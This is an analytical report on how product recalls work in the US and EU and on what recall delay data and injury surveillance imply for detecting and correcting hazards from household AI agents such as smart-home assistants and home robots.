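# What Consumer Product Recall History Predicts About Governing AI Agents in Homes

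## How a household hazard becomes a recall, and what AI agents do in homes

A product recall is an organised action to repair, replace, refund or withdraw a product that people have already bought. In the United States, the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an independent federal agency, oversees recalls of most household goods. It has jurisdiction over about 15,000 types of product, excluding cars, food, medical devices and some other goods, according to its *Product Safety Planning, Reporting, and Recall Handbook* (2021). In fiscal year 2019, the agency coordinated 259 voluntary recalls covering about 20 million units, according to *Consumer Product Safety Commission* (2020), an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO).

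Household AI agents are a newer type of product that chooses and carries out actions in a home through connected appliances, a robot body or a conversational device. One example is a speaker that preheats the oven when someone mentions dinner. When an agent contributes to an injury, somebody has to notice, tell a regulator, agree on a remedy and get it into people's homes. Recalls of heaters, cribs and toys have followed these steps for decades, often with delays. The question is which of these delays would persist, shrink or grow with AI agents.

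### One oven, from first burn to repair

In some units of a hypothetical countertop oven, the relay that switches the heating element sticks shut, so the oven keeps heating after the timer ends. One owner finds a scorched worktop and throws the oven away. Another complains to the shop. A third burns a hand and goes to hospital, where staff may or may not note the oven in the visit record.

The CPSC can learn of a hazard from hospital reports or consumer complaints, but its staff regard companies as potentially the fastest source, because warranty returns, insurance claims, lawsuits and complaints reach them early. Section 15(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act therefore requires manufacturers, importers, distributors and retailers to report to the CPSC. They must do so immediately once their information reasonably suggests that a product breaks a safety rule, poses an unreasonable danger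 of killing or badly injuring someone, or has a defect that might amount to a substantial product hazard. A substantial product hazard, the legal threshold for a recall, is a defect or rule violation that creates a substantial risk of injury to the public.

"Immediately" means within 24 hours. A company that is unsure whether its information is reportable may investigate first, normally for no more than 10 working days. CPSC staff tell businesses that the duty to report can apply even if nobody has been hurt, and the handbook adds that a firm must report even if it has not found the root cause. The reporting threshold is deliberately lower than the recall threshold. A defect that *could* create a substantial hazard is enough to require a report, and many reports lead to no corrective action.

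Once a case is open, CPSC staff gather evidence and try to reach a preliminary determination that the product has a defect that creates a substantial product hazard. A defect may lie in the design, the materials, a production error, the warnings or the instructions. A product is not defective just because it is dangerous. The handbook's example is a kitchen knife, which has to be sharp to be useful, though a knife with a blade prone to snapping may well be defective. Staff then weigh the pattern of the defect, the number of units sold, and the severity and likelihood of injury, any one of which can be enough to make the hazard substantial. They also grade the hazard, with Class A, the most serious, covering cases where death or grievous injury is likely, or serious injury is very likely.

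The sticking relay would probably qualify. The agency could then try to order a recall, but it must generally hold an administrative hearing first, and the firm can challenge the order in court. Staff therefore negotiate with firms. GAO found that 131 product defect investigations ended in voluntary corrective action between 2016 and 2019, while the agency had brought only six administrative cases for mandatory recalls since 2010. The oven stays on sale during a contested case unless a court stops the sales. The agency must also give the firm a chance to comment before publicly naming its product.

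The agreed remedy goes into a corrective action plan, which CPSC calls a recall when it includes a public announcement and a remedy for consumers. This report also uses "recall" for a hazard repaired by a software update. According to CPSC's *Recall Checklist*, the firm stops production, identifies the affected model numbers and date codes, isolates its stock and tells its distributors to stop selling.

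The owner then has to see the notice, recognise the oven and act on it. The firm sends the CPSC monthly progress reports, which also cover the ovens nobody has brought back. The usual measure of success is the correction rate, the share of recalled units that the firm has repaired, replaced or refunded. The agency closes the case when it judges that the firm has carried out the plan adequately, even if many uncorrected ovens are still in kitchens.

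### Four stages of delay

That path divides into four stages. Total delay is their sum:

total delay = detection + reporting + decision + correction

| Stage | Starts when | Ends when | Clock in the US system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The hazardous product first goes on sale | The firm or the CPSC holds information that points to the hazard | None |
| Reporting | The firm holds that information | The CPSC has the firm's report | 24 hours, or up to 10 working days if the firm is unsure |
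| Decision | The CPSC has the report | The firm or the CPSC announces a remedy | Staff targets (2019) of 85 working days to a preliminary determination and 90 more to an accepted plan |
| Correction | The announcement goes out | The owner's unit is safe or out of use | Monthly progress reports from the firm |

The total delay varies from unit to unit. Two ovens from the same batch share the first three delays, but one owner may send the oven back within a week and the other may never hear of the recall. Some stages can also be absent. For example, there is effectively no reporting delay if hospital records alert the CPSC before the firm has noticed anything. Published figures for "time to recall" start from different points, such as first sale, first awareness or first report, so a figure is of little use unless its starting point is given.

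The official time targets cover only the middle of the process, and nothing comparable limits how long a hazard can go unnoticed. A case that used all the time allowed by both decision targets would take 175 working days, or about 35 weeks, before the firm announced anything. These targets are goals, and the agency may not always meet them.

The Fast Track programme, which the CPSC introduced in 1995, shortens the decision stage. The firm reports the defect, stops selling the product and offers consumers a refund, repair or replacement. In exchange, CPSC staff say, they make no preliminary determination. CPSC's *How to Conduct a Recall* sets a limit of 20 working days for starting such a recall, which is four weeks instead of 35. According to an older edition of CPSC's *Recall Handbook*, about half of all recalls were Fast Track.

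The programme lets the firm avoid an official finding that its product was defective, and consumers get an earlier remedy. It also skips the extended technical review that would otherwise establish what went wrong. That hardly matters for a sticking relay, but if nobody fully understands why an AI system failed, a quick remedy might leave the cause in place.

### Voluntary and mandatory standards

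The difficulty of the decision stage depends a good deal on which kind of safety standard applies. A mandatory standard is a specification that a product must legally meet before sale. Children's toys, for example, have to meet limits on lead and other chemicals, and garage door openers need a mechanism that keeps the door from trapping people. A voluntary standard is a specification that a standards body writes, usually with industry, consumer groups and government staff, and the law does not by itself require firms to follow it. CPSC staff have helped develop voluntary standards for high chairs, candles and fuel containers, among other products. The agency cannot issue a mandatory rule where a voluntary standard would adequately reduce the risk and firms are likely to comply with it.

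If a product violates a mandatory standard, staff can cite the rule. Otherwise, they have to show that the product has a defect and that the risk is substantial, which GAO describes as generally more complex. Meeting a standard is not a defence in itself, since a compliant product can still be defective.

Mandatory standards also let inspectors find problems before sale. From 2016 to 2019, the CPSC identified 82 percent of its regulated-product violations through import surveillance, often involving tracking labels or lead content. An inspector at a port can test paint for lead, but it is much harder to find out what a home robot will do when a toddler grabs its arm, and someone would first have to write a standard for what the robot should do.

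### The European counterpart

In the European Union, national authorities share this work. The General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since 13 December 2024, requires consumer products to be safe and fills gaps left by more specific EU laws. A manufacturer that believes its product is dangerous must take corrective measures, up to a recall, and inform the authorities through an online portal. National authorities then circulate alerts, much of whose content is public, through a shared system called Safety Gate, so that a hazard found in one country prompts checks in the others. In a recall, the firm must directly contact every affected customer it can identify, whereas the American process relies heavily on owners noticing an announcement at the correction stage. The firm must also normally offer a choice of at least two of repair, replacement and refund.

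### What AI agents were doing in homes in late 2026

The most common household AI agents are assistants that operate connected appliances, such as Amazon's Alexa+, a version of its voice assistant built on generative AI. Outlook Business' *Amazon’s Alexa+ Rolled Out to 100,000 Users, CEO Andy Jassy Reveals* reported that Alexa+ had reached only about 100,000 users by May 2025, when some 600 million Alexa devices were in use. By October 2026 it was free to all Prime subscribers on Echo speakers and displays, tablets, the app and the web (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*). That month Amazon (2026) announced that "hundreds of millions of customers" were using "the new Alexa experiences", and launched a $99.99 Echo Dot speaker that connects directly to lights, locks and thermostats.

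Amazon did not define the phrase, and some of its "hundreds of millions" may have used only Alexa for Shopping, the assistant inside its shop. Constantin (2026) reported in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* that more than 400 million customers had used that assistant in the preceding 12 months. The number of homes in which Alexa+ turns devices on and off is certainly smaller, and could be much smaller.

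When Amazon launched Alexa+ in Japan on 28 October 2026, one of its managers said that Alexa had carried out more than 2.6 billion smart-home actions there in the past year (*生成AI搭載の次世代パーソナルアシスタント「Alexa+」国内で提供開始！*, 2026). That is about seven million a day. If one action in a million went wrong in a way that could hurt someone, Japan alone would see about seven such events a day. The one-in-a-million rate is illustrative, and the older Alexa, which mostly follows set commands, carried out nearly all of the actions.

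Google's equivalent is Gemini for Home, which replaces Google Assistant on speakers and displays. According to Google's *Empowering service providers and hardware partners with Gemini for Home*, the company's home software interfaces reach "hundreds of millions of devices". That figure counts equipment the software can connect to, so it is a poor guide to how many households have switched to Gemini. Grush (2026), in *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home*, reported that Google will end support for Assistant on speakers and displays in August 2027, so owners will have to upgrade or buy newer hardware. Apple's home hub, HomeView, was due to reach buyers in November 2026. Finished units had reportedly sat in warehouses for most of a year while the company worked on its assistant, Siri, according to Pearl (2026), in *Apple's HomeViews Reportedly Collected Dust in Warehouses*.

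Robots that move and handle objects are far rarer. Robot vacuum cleaners have been in homes for more than twenty years, but most of them only clean floors. The humanoid closest to reaching homes is NEO, from the Norwegian-American company 1X. Mielnik (2026), in *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*, reported in July that buyers put down a $200 deposit towards a price of $20,000, or $499 a month, and that the first US deliveries were promised for the end of 2026.

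It is doubtful that any customer has a NEO yet. In late October, *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026), an article in the Russian magazine Компьютерра, reported in its headline that humanoids had reached apartments, but a robot can be on sale before any are delivered. On 3 November, Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, still called NEO "upcoming" and described 1X employees using spare robot heads to run their home electronics. It is unconfirmed whether 1X has since begun deliveries.

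Rival robots are expected later. Tesla now aims to deliver its Optimus robot to customers in late 2027 and is still having trouble with the robot's hands, durability and AI, according to *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026). *Media Monitor* (2026) reported that Tuesday Labs, a New York startup, is taking deposits on a home robot called Voxel for delivery in 2028 or later. The founder of LinkerBot estimates that about 20,000 humanoids were installed worldwide in all settings in 2025 and that only a few thousand were working, according to Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026). The estimates don't include the share in homes.

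NEO also complicates the definition of an agent because, at first, human operators will control it remotely for at least some of its work. If it drops a pan of hot oil, the cause could be the hardware, the AI or the remote operator, and an investigator would need records on all three.

The remaining kind is conversational toys and companions. A typical one is a soft toy or small desktop robot with a microphone, a speaker and a connection to a language model, so a child can hold an open-ended conversation with it. Curio, Miko and FoloToy have all sold such products. Sales figures are hard to find, and the category is hard to define, since Amazon sells a children's version of the Echo Dot and Google has been making Gemini's bedtime stories more expressive. The worry is what such a toy tells a child or encourages the child to do, since it has little power to burn or crush anyone. Recall systems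 have much less experience with this than with physical hazards.

### Why the comparison is uncertain

Recall history comes mostly from products like ovens, which have a fixed design and a fault that behaves much the same way in every affected unit. Household AI agents differ because their behaviour varies, many of them share the same model, and their software changes. Each of these differences could lengthen or shorten the delay before a recall.

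An agent's behaviour varies with its instructions and surroundings. An engineer can take an oven apart and find a welded relay, but an assistant might work perfectly in the laboratory and leave the oven on only when two people speak at once or someone phrases a request in an unusual way. CPSC staff look for a pattern of defect and the conditions in which it appears, and it could take them longer to find a pattern in such scattered failures. But the company may have a log of every command, which makers of ordinary ovens don't have, and could detect a defect sooner if it checks the log and recognises the failures.

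One model can also serve many devices. After a household switches to Gemini for Home, its compatible devices, including any it adds later, always use Gemini, according to Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant*. Google is offering the same system to other hardware makers. A firm can limit a conventional recall by tracing the bad relays to certain date codes, but a fault in a shared model isn't confined to a batch and may reach every connected home at once. People may also notice it sooner, because a thousand homes would be producing the same odd result. But if the assistant misuses an oven that works properly, the oven's maker and the assistant's provider may each think the other should report it, assuming the law covers the software at all.

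Software can also change after sale. In November 2026, Google issued at least two updates to its home products, the second of which fixed bugs in follow-up commands and in stopping media playback (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). The most obvious gain over the old system is remote correction, in which a firm changes or disables a function over the internet without waiting for the owner to mail anything back. But an update can also introduce a hazard to a product that was safe when the customer bought it, and it can erase evidence. Suppose an assistant leaves an oven on in March, the company replaces the model in April, and the owner complains in May. CPSC staff often ask a firm for samples of the product, but a speaker bought in May runs the new software. Unless the company has kept the old version and its logs, nobody can reproduce the failure.

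## What recall datasets show about delay

Anyone can look up when a recalled toy first went on sale and when the firm recalled it. It is much harder to find out when the firm learned of the hazard, which would show whether it was slow to notice or slow to act. Researchers who study time to recall have therefore measured from whatever starting date their data allowed, and their average delays range from under a year to more than three years. Much of that variation comes from the choice of starting date and cases.

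### Toys, counted from first sale

Hora, Bapuji and Roth (2011), in *Safety hazard and time to recall*, counted the days from first sale to recall for 528 US toy recalls by 216 firms between 1993 and 2008. They classed a recall as preventive if the firm issued it before anyone had reported an injury or damage, and as reactive if it followed such a report. Preventive recalls came about 750 days after first sale and reactive ones about 150 days sooner, according to strategy+business's digest of the paper, *Shortening the Time Line for a Recall*. Because 62 percent of the recalls were preventive, the overall average was roughly 690 days, or just under two years.

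Firms were slower to recall products when nobody had been hurt and they had found the problem themselves. Hora and colleagues suggest that public reports of injuries force firms to act, while investors tend to see a preventive recall as an admission of guilt, so some firms may put it off to protect their market value. The delay may also arise because a fault that has hurt nobody can go unnoticed for years, however willing the firm is to act, while a toy that hurts children in its first months draws complaints early.

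Time from first sale to recall does not distinguish slow detection from slow decision. A recall at 750 days could mean that nobody knew of the hazard for 700 days and the recall then took 50 days of prompt work, or that the hazard was known after 50 days and 700 days of stalling followed. Better injury surveillance would speed up detection, but reducing the stalling would take stronger enforcement.

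The same ambiguity affects the finding on defects. Design flaws, such as small magnets that a child can pry loose and swallow, accounted for 76 percent of the recalls, and those recalls took about 130 days longer than recalls for manufacturing faults, such as lead paint. Hora and colleagues argue that a manufacturing fault is easier to trace because the material usually comes from one source and the problem often affects several firms. A firm that announces a design flaw has to blame itself and may reveal its designs to competitors. But a loose magnet may also take longer to discover than lead, which a laboratory can find in an afternoon.

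Muralidharan, Hora and Bapuji (2022), in *Hazard severity and time to recall*, extended the record to 833 toy recalls by 445 firms between 1988 and 2018, again measuring delay from first sale. They found that severe hazards lengthened the delay for firms that had issued recalls before, for toys with design defects and for expensive toys.

The result for experienced firms surprised the researchers, who had expected them to handle a dangerous product faster because they knew the procedure. They attribute this mostly to cost and blame. Muralidharan told his employer, MacEwan University (2021), that a firm that has been through a severe recall remembers what it cost and may be wary of another, and that refunds and replacements are more expensive when the product's price is high. In *Parents should do research on toy recalls before buying Christmas gifts*, a newspaper-style account of the research,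 he adds that a firm facing a severe design defect may prefer to finish a detailed investigation, establish who was accountable and decide on a remedy before announcing anything. With a manufacturing fault, the firm can rely on consumers to assume that an overseas factory was responsible.

The researchers inferred these motives from dates, prices and defect types, with no record of what managers were thinking. Expensive toys probably sell in smaller numbers, so complaints about them would accumulate more slowly even at an honest firm. A firm with several past recalls may just be a large one whose toys stay on sale for years. However, slow detection doesn't easily explain why the delays appear when the hazard is severe, since a serious injury ought to be easier to notice than a scratch. Unless severe injuries were also much rarer, this favours the researchers' view that some firms were reluctant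 to recall toys.

A firm's distance from the customer also seems to affect delay. In the 2011 data, toy companies took much longer than retailers to announce recalls. *Role of hazard severity on the effect of a firm's supply chain* (2026), a student project covering 400 toy products, found that this gap was significantly wider when the hazard was severe. Retailers hear complaints directly from customers, so part of the gap may again be due to earlier detection.

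### Cars, counted from the maker's awareness

Carmakers have to disclose more than toy firms. US law requires a carmaker that recalls vehicles to send the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) a chronology of the main events that led to the decision. For *The Recall Decision Exposed*, Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2021) had research assistants go through 82,785 files to extract these chronologies for 2,120 recalls by 27 makers between 2009 and 2018. They took the first date in each chronology as the day the maker became aware of the defect, and measured the time from then to the recall.

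The automakers' recalls took an average of 282 days. Averages by maker ranged from 124 days at Jaguar to 733 at Suzuki. In one of the quicker cases, a supplier told General Motors on 28 April 2015 about a fault in a machine that assembled steering parts. GM opened an investigation three days later and decided on a recall on 26 June, 59 days after the warning. Other GM recalls took from 5 to 2,581 days.

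Recalls covering up to 500 vehicles took about 120 days on average, while those covering more than 250,000 took over 570. Astvansh and colleagues infer that makers act more slowly when a defect affects many vehicles. Delay could also make recalls larger, because a maker that takes an extra year to decide may keep building cars with the defect. Recalls that NHTSA had prompted were slower than voluntary ones in nine of the ten years, which the researchers suspect is because the regulator steps in after a maker has delayed. It may also step in on the harder cases.

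Counting delay from when the maker learns of a defect leaves out the time taken to detect it, and this can reverse a ranking. Eilert and colleagues had earlier studied 201 car recalls from 1999 to 2012, counting from the day NHTSA opened a formal investigation, and found that Toyota had the shortest average delay, about 214 days. Astvansh and colleagues counted from awareness and found that Toyota's average was 429 days, one of the longer ones. The samples cover different years and kinds of recall, so the starting point may not explain the whole difference. But counting from an official investigation leaves out any time the maker already knew about the defect.

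One weakness of the awareness date is that the maker supplies it. To test the date, Astvansh and colleagues searched 1.6 million complaints in NHTSA's files for any that described the same defect before the maker's stated awareness. They found such complaints for only 21 recalls, or 1 percent. In one, the owner of a 2009 Mazda6 complained in June 2011 that the screws holding the door latch had come loose and fallen out. Mazda's chronology for the recall began 23 months later, in May 2013. Substituting the complaint dates added only 4.5 days to the overall average delay. The result is reassuring but limited, because outsiders can't check the chronology against warranty claims and dealers' reports, which stay inside the company.

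The effect of severity on recall delay also seems to differ between cars and toys. Muralidharan contrasts his toy result with the car industry, where he says firms with recall experience tend to recall severe defects quickly. But Eilert and colleagues found that, overall, severe car defects took longer to reach a recall. Both could be true if severity slows recalls and experience speeds them up, but it would be unwise to generalize from either industry.

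### Firms that kept quiet

For household products, the nearest equivalent to the car chronologies is the settlements the CPSC reaches when it fines firms for failing in their legal duty to report. These settlements often give the dates. *Hazardous Waits* (Lincoln, 2008), written for the consumer group Public Citizen, collected 46 such cases from 2002 to 2007, all of which ended in a recall.

The firms took an average of 993 days to report after learning of the hazard, far past the legal limit. The CPSC then took another 209 days on average to tell the public. The two delays total about 3.3 years, and more than four fifths of that time passed before the firms reported. These are minimum figures, because Lincoln assumed the shortest possible gap wherever a settlement gave only a month or a year.

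One case resembles the hypothetical oven with the sticking relay. Hamilton Beach/Proctor-Silex sold countertop toasters whose heating elements could stay on after the toast had popped up. The company took at least 678 days to report the fault, and the recall followed at least 155 days later, by which time there were 230 complaints. Hoover took longer. By November 1999 it had at least four reports of a vacuum cleaner switch overheating and catching fire, had redesigned the switch and refitted similar models in its own stock. It told the CPSC only in July 2004, after the agency had asked for a report. The count eventually reached 260 incidents, including 141 fires.

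The National Association of Manufacturers called the report misleading because it covered only about 2 percent of CPSC recalls, according to Wutkowski's Reuters article *Safety agency slow to publicize hazards*. The objection is sound because Lincoln's sample consists of firms that the agency had fined for being late, so the 993-day average describes bad cases, not the norm. The 209-day figure is a little less suspect, since nobody selected the cases for the agency's slowness, but a firm that has hidden a hazard for years is probably also difficult to negotiate with.

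In its reply, the CPSC cited its Fast Track programme. A spokesman said that 60 percent of the agency's roughly 450 annual recalls went through the programme, according to the news report *Group Deplores Delays in Notice on Unsafe Products* (2008), and the agency's figures showed that 90 percent of those took no more than 20 working days. CPSC's *2008 Performance and Accountability Report* (2008) gave a similar share. By those figures, a little over half of all recalls reached the public within about four weeks of the firm's report.

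The critics and the agency could both be right because they were timing different things. The Fast Track clock starts when the firm reports, so it excludes any earlier delay. Rose Art, a toy company, first heard in January 1998 that hot soap from its soap-making kit had burned a child. It reported to the CPSC on 14 February 2002, after ten such burns, and the recall came exactly four weeks later. That would be a prompt recall by the agency's measure, although the company had known about the hazard for four years.

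Public Citizen (2008) asked the CPSC for the dates when firms, the agency and the public had learned of each hazard that led to a recall, which would have settled how common such cases are. The CPSC had called the group's study unrepresentative, but it refused the whole request, citing nine legal provisions. Government audits have since measured the agency's part of the delay, but not the firms'.

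| Source | Cases | Clock starts | Clock stops | Result | Stages included |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hora and colleagues | 528 toy recalls | First sale | Recall | About 750 days if preventive, 600 if reactive | Detection, reporting, decision |
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 833 toy recalls | First sale | Recall | For severe hazards, longer with past recalls, design defects or high prices | Detection, reporting, decision |
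| Astvansh and colleagues | 2,120 car recalls | Maker's awareness | Recall | 282 days | Reporting, decision |
| Lincoln | 46 fined firms | Firm's awareness | Firm's report | At least 993 days | Reporting |
| Lincoln | The same 46 | Firm's report | Public notice | At least 209 days | Decision |
| CPSC | Fast Track recalls | Firm's report | Recall | Within 20 days in over 90 percent of cases | Decision |

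### Hazards that never became recalls

Every row in the table leaves out products that were never recalled, some of them deadly. Public Interest Network's *Safe at Home 2025* (2025) counted 305 recalls in 2024 and linked 15 deaths to the recalled products. It linked another 10 deaths and 31 injuries to products whose makers would not agree to a recall, so the CPSC issued warnings on its own. A study of recall timing would therefore miss the products involved in 10 of those 25 deaths. CPSC (2025) put the year's total of recalls and warnings at 369, which suggests about 64 warnings if the two counts are comparable.

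Recall datasets leave out hazardous products that were never recalled. This biases the average time to recall, probably making the system look faster than it is, and means that the average can rise when enforcement improves. Suppose that 100 products are hazardous, that firms recall 60 of them after 300 days, and that the other 40 stay on the market indefinitely. The recorded average is 300 days. If a tougher regulator then forces recalls of 20 of the remaining products after 1,500 days, the average doubles to 600 days, even though consumers are safer.

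A dataset's end date causes a milder version of the same problem. A toy that went on sale in 2016 can appear in data ending in 2018 only if the firm recalled it within about two years, so delays for recent products look shorter than they are. Researchers can correct for this if they know how many hazardous products are still on sale, but hardly anyone does.

Academic work has done little to fill the gap. In *A cross-disciplinary review of product recall research*, Li, Bapuji and colleagues examined 168 studies and found that most dealt with the consequences of recalls, with much less on what happens before and during them. Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) report in *Product Recall* that the evidence in marketing research comes entirely from the United States and mostly from cars, food and consumer goods.

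### From toys and cars to household AI agents

None of these studies covers household AI agents, so any lesson for them is an inference. The closest match in the toy data is a design defect in an expensive product. Like a design flaw, a fault in a shared model reaches every device, and the company that built the model can't blame an overseas factory. A humanoid robot is expensive, and even with cheap speakers, switching off a faulty function on millions of them could hurt the company in other ways. The car data point in the same direction, since the largest recalls took more than four times as long as the smallest.

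If the toy pattern held for AI agents in homes, a firm would have the most reason to hesitate when the hazard was greatest, such as when an assistant turns on an empty oven or a robot falls on someone.

This argument is probably weakest on the cost of the remedy. The researchers found that high-priced toys take longer to recall, which they attribute partly to the expense of refunds and replacements. An update costs very little per device, so a firm that can fix the fault remotely has less reason to wait. Earlier work by Hora and Bapuji on more than 500 toy recalls offers a hint of this. Georgia Tech's *Study Reveals What Companies Should Do to Recover from Product Recalls* reported that recalls offering an exchange came sooner than those offering a refund, although reactive recalls were also more likely to offer exchanges. An update would not remove the embarrassment of admitting the fault,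 and it would not help with a robot whose arm is too strong.

The inference also depends on why design defects are slow to be recalled. If firms are reluctant to admit them, makers of AI agents may be just as reluctant. If the defects are hard to notice, an agent's command logs could shorten the delay.

Blame is also complicated because the company that sells the device may not have made the model. An appliance maker that uses Google's assistant could treat a bad answer as a supplier's fault. By the toy researchers' reasoning, that should make it more willing to announce a recall. The evidence on whether firms act faster when a supplier is at fault is mixed. Li and colleagues cite research showing that firms take longer when a supplier caused the defect. In the car data, 47 percent of recalls involved a supplier, and these were quicker than the others in six of the ten years, although they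 took more steps.

Even if all of this carried over to AI agents, it would be hard to measure. An agent's software changes after sale, so delay would be better measured from the release of the faulty version than from the first sale. Updates also make it easier to correct a hazard without announcing it. Hoover could quietly refit the vacuum cleaners in its warehouse, but it could not reach the ones in people's homes without telling the owners. A company that controls an agent's software can update every unit overnight. The owners would be safer, but unless the company reported the fault, there would be no recall and no date for measuring the delay. The dataset would then be missing the fastest corrections as well as the hazards that nobody fixed.

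## How injury records and complaints reveal a hazard

Recall dates don't show how long a hazard existed before anyone knew about it. To detect hazards, regulators rely on hospital records, death records, complaints from the public and the files that companies keep on their own products. These sources work best when a product injures people often and in an obvious way. They are less suited to detecting an AI agent that occasionally leaves an oven on, because the injuries it causes are neither frequent nor obvious.

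### The hospital sample

The CPSC's main source is the National Electronic Injury Surveillance System (NEISS), a sample of hospital emergency departments that it designed in 1972. According to CPSC's *NEISS Frequently Asked Questions*, a coordinator goes through each hospital's emergency records at the end of the day, picks out injuries involving consumer products, and gives each a code from a list of hundreds of products. The coordinator also enters details such as the patient's age and diagnosis, and adds a narrative of up to 400 characters. The narrative includes a brand name only if hospital staff wrote it down.

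Because the hospitals are a random sample, staff can scale up their records into national estimates. CPSC's *Supporting Statement for Collection of Information* (2025) describes a sample of 100 hospitals out of 4,723, each weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection. The sample includes 43 of the country's 2,984 small hospitals, so one injury at a sampled small hospital stands for about 69 nationally. When hospitals drop out, staff raise the weights of the others. Only 77 of the 100 were taking part at the start of 2025, according to the statement's justification section. With 31 small hospitals reporting, each small-hospital injury stands for about 96.

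The estimates have wide margins of error. In 2023, the sample contained 3,713 injuries involving general household appliances, which gave a national estimate of 148,696 and a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 123,000 to 175,000. An assistant could cause 10,000 appliance injuries a year and the total could still fall within that range. A change from one year to the next is somewhat easier to detect, because most of the same hospitals report in both years.

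CPSC collects injury records fairly quickly. Its *Coding Options* asks hospitals to submit records within five days of treatment, and in 2023 the agency had half of them within seven days and 90 percent within 52. Recognising that scattered records have a common cause takes longer.

The NEISS sample leaves out people who go to a family doctor or treat a burn at home. Staff use a statistical model to estimate how many people doctors treat outside emergency departments, as CPSC's *Death and Injury Report 2024* explains. The model extrapolates partly from emergency cases, so it is unlikely to reveal a hazard that those cases miss. NEISS also leaves out accidents in which nobody got hurt, even if someone nearly did.

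Even a complete record gives little evidence of cause. The CPSC describes the injuries as "associated with (but not necessarily caused by)" a product. To learn more, its staff have to interview the patient or a relative. Out of an expected 450,000 product injuries a year, they choose about 7,000 for follow-up, reach 1,025 people and complete 750 investigations, or one for every 600 records.

### Deaths, complaints and company files

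State health departments supply death certificates in cases that involve consumer products. A certificate gives an official cause, such as smoke inhalation, but rarely the brand or the sequence of events. Coroners' reports can include more detail. CPSC's *MECAP News* (2020), a digest of reports from medical examiners and coroners, describes a one-year-old who died after falling from the steps of a swimming pool. Video showed that the child was in the water for 15 minutes, and without it the coroner might have known only that the child had drowned.

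Consumers, health workers and public officials can file reports about products through SaferProducts.gov, which the CPSC opened in 2011. The agency sends each report to the manufacturer, which can comment on or dispute it, and publishes it without vouching for its accuracy. In 2026 the agency asked to continue collecting this information, and it expects about 3,056 manufacturers to send 5,045 responses a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Keep Reporting Faulty Toasters*. Those responses include confidentiality requests and small-manufacturer registrations, so the total doesn't show how many complaints arrive.

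A SaferProducts.gov report normally identifies the product and its maker, which a hospital record often does not. But people file a report only if they suspect the product. A person whose AI assistant left the oven on may assume they forgot to turn it off.

The CPSC receives more than 525,000 cases a year from complaints, death records and news stories. Staff choose about 4,000 of these to follow up and complete 2,950 follow-ups, or 74 percent, compared with 11 percent for hospital cases. The difference is probably because people who complain want to talk and leave their contact details, while hospitals send records without names. Complaints are a poor measure of how common an injury is, but they are often more useful than hospital records for finding out what happened.

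Companies hold the most detailed evidence, which may include serial numbers and returned units, but outsiders seldom see it before a recall or a legal settlement. When an AI agent controls an appliance, the complaint can also go to the wrong company. An owner may tell the oven's maker that the oven "turned itself on", and the maker may test it, find nothing wrong and close the case.

### The replacement planned for 2027

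Until 2025, many NEISS hospitals also recorded injuries with no product involved, such as a fall on bare ground, for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *Modernization or Misstep* (Griffin, 2026) reports that this programme shut down abruptly during staff and budget cuts. As a result, an injury involving an AI agent may now be missing from the data if the patient never mentions the device.

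In July 2026, CPSC (2026) announced NEISS-R, a replacement for the rest of the system that should be fully running by the start of 2027. The agency acknowledged that the old system had no participating hospitals in 14 states and had made rare and fast-emerging hazards harder to identify. Under NEISS-R, 100 hospitals across all 50 states will send electronic records to a contractor, KONZA Health, which will filter them and pass the relevant parts to CPSC. CPSC will then use AI to check the data and look for patterns, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Trump administration softens demand for hospitals to share emergency room medical records* (2026).

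The number of injury records should rise from about 400,000 a year to two million, according to Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces Updated National Electronic Injury Surveillance System* (2026). The number of participating hospitals is rising by less than half, so most of the new records would have to come from larger hospitals or a wider selection of injuries.

The plan has run into a privacy dispute. Seitz, Rosenfeld and Tahir (2026) reported in *Trump Administration Demands Hospitals Share Emergency Room Records* that the agency had pressed hospitals to give the contractor the names, addresses and diagnoses of all emergency patients, and that the contractor had called participation mandatory. The CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, later said it was voluntary. Twelve Democratic lawmakers asked for a suspension in September, and four had asked for a pause by November.

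Feldman has not said how many hospitals have agreed to join. If the hospitals that refuse differ from those that accept, two million records could give a worse national estimate than 400,000 from a random sample. The two million records could still help find new hazards, since a cluster of strange burns is worth investigating even if the hospitals reporting it aren't representative.

### How many homes it takes

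The number of reports that a hazard generates depends on three quantities:

expected reports per year = homes × injuries per home-year × share reported

Suppose, for illustration, that an agent causes one injury a year for every 10,000 homes using it, and that people report 10 percent of injuries. In 100,000 homes, the agent would cause ten injuries a year, and people would report one. In one million homes, it would cause 100 injuries a year, and people would report ten.

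Reports average one a year, so there is a 37 percent chance that a given year will bring none. Staff usually need several similar reports to see a pattern. The table assumes they need five, although a single death could be enough.

| Homes | Injuries per year | Reports per year | Average wait for five reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.1 | 50 years |
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 | 5 years |
| 1 million | 100 | 10 | 6 months |
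| 10 million | 1,000 | 100 | 18 days |

Staff would therefore discover faults in a popular agent much sooner than in a rare one, but in every row about 50 people have been injured by the time the fifth report arrives. To reduce that number, either more of the injured people have to report or staff have to recognise the hazard from fewer reports.

Hospital data capture a smaller share of injuries than the assumed 10 percent. Each appliance injury in the NEISS sample represents about 40 nationally, so even if all 100 people injured in a million homes went to an emergency department, the sample would include two or three of them.

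Software updates make detection even harder. If a fault exists only in a version that a company replaces after one month, a million homes would have about eight injuries and, on average, less than one report in that time.

An absence of injuries is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks. If the true rate is *r* injuries per home-year, the chance of seeing none in *n* home-years is about e^(−*rn*). That chance is 5 percent when *rn* is about 3, so after *n* home-years without an injury, the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

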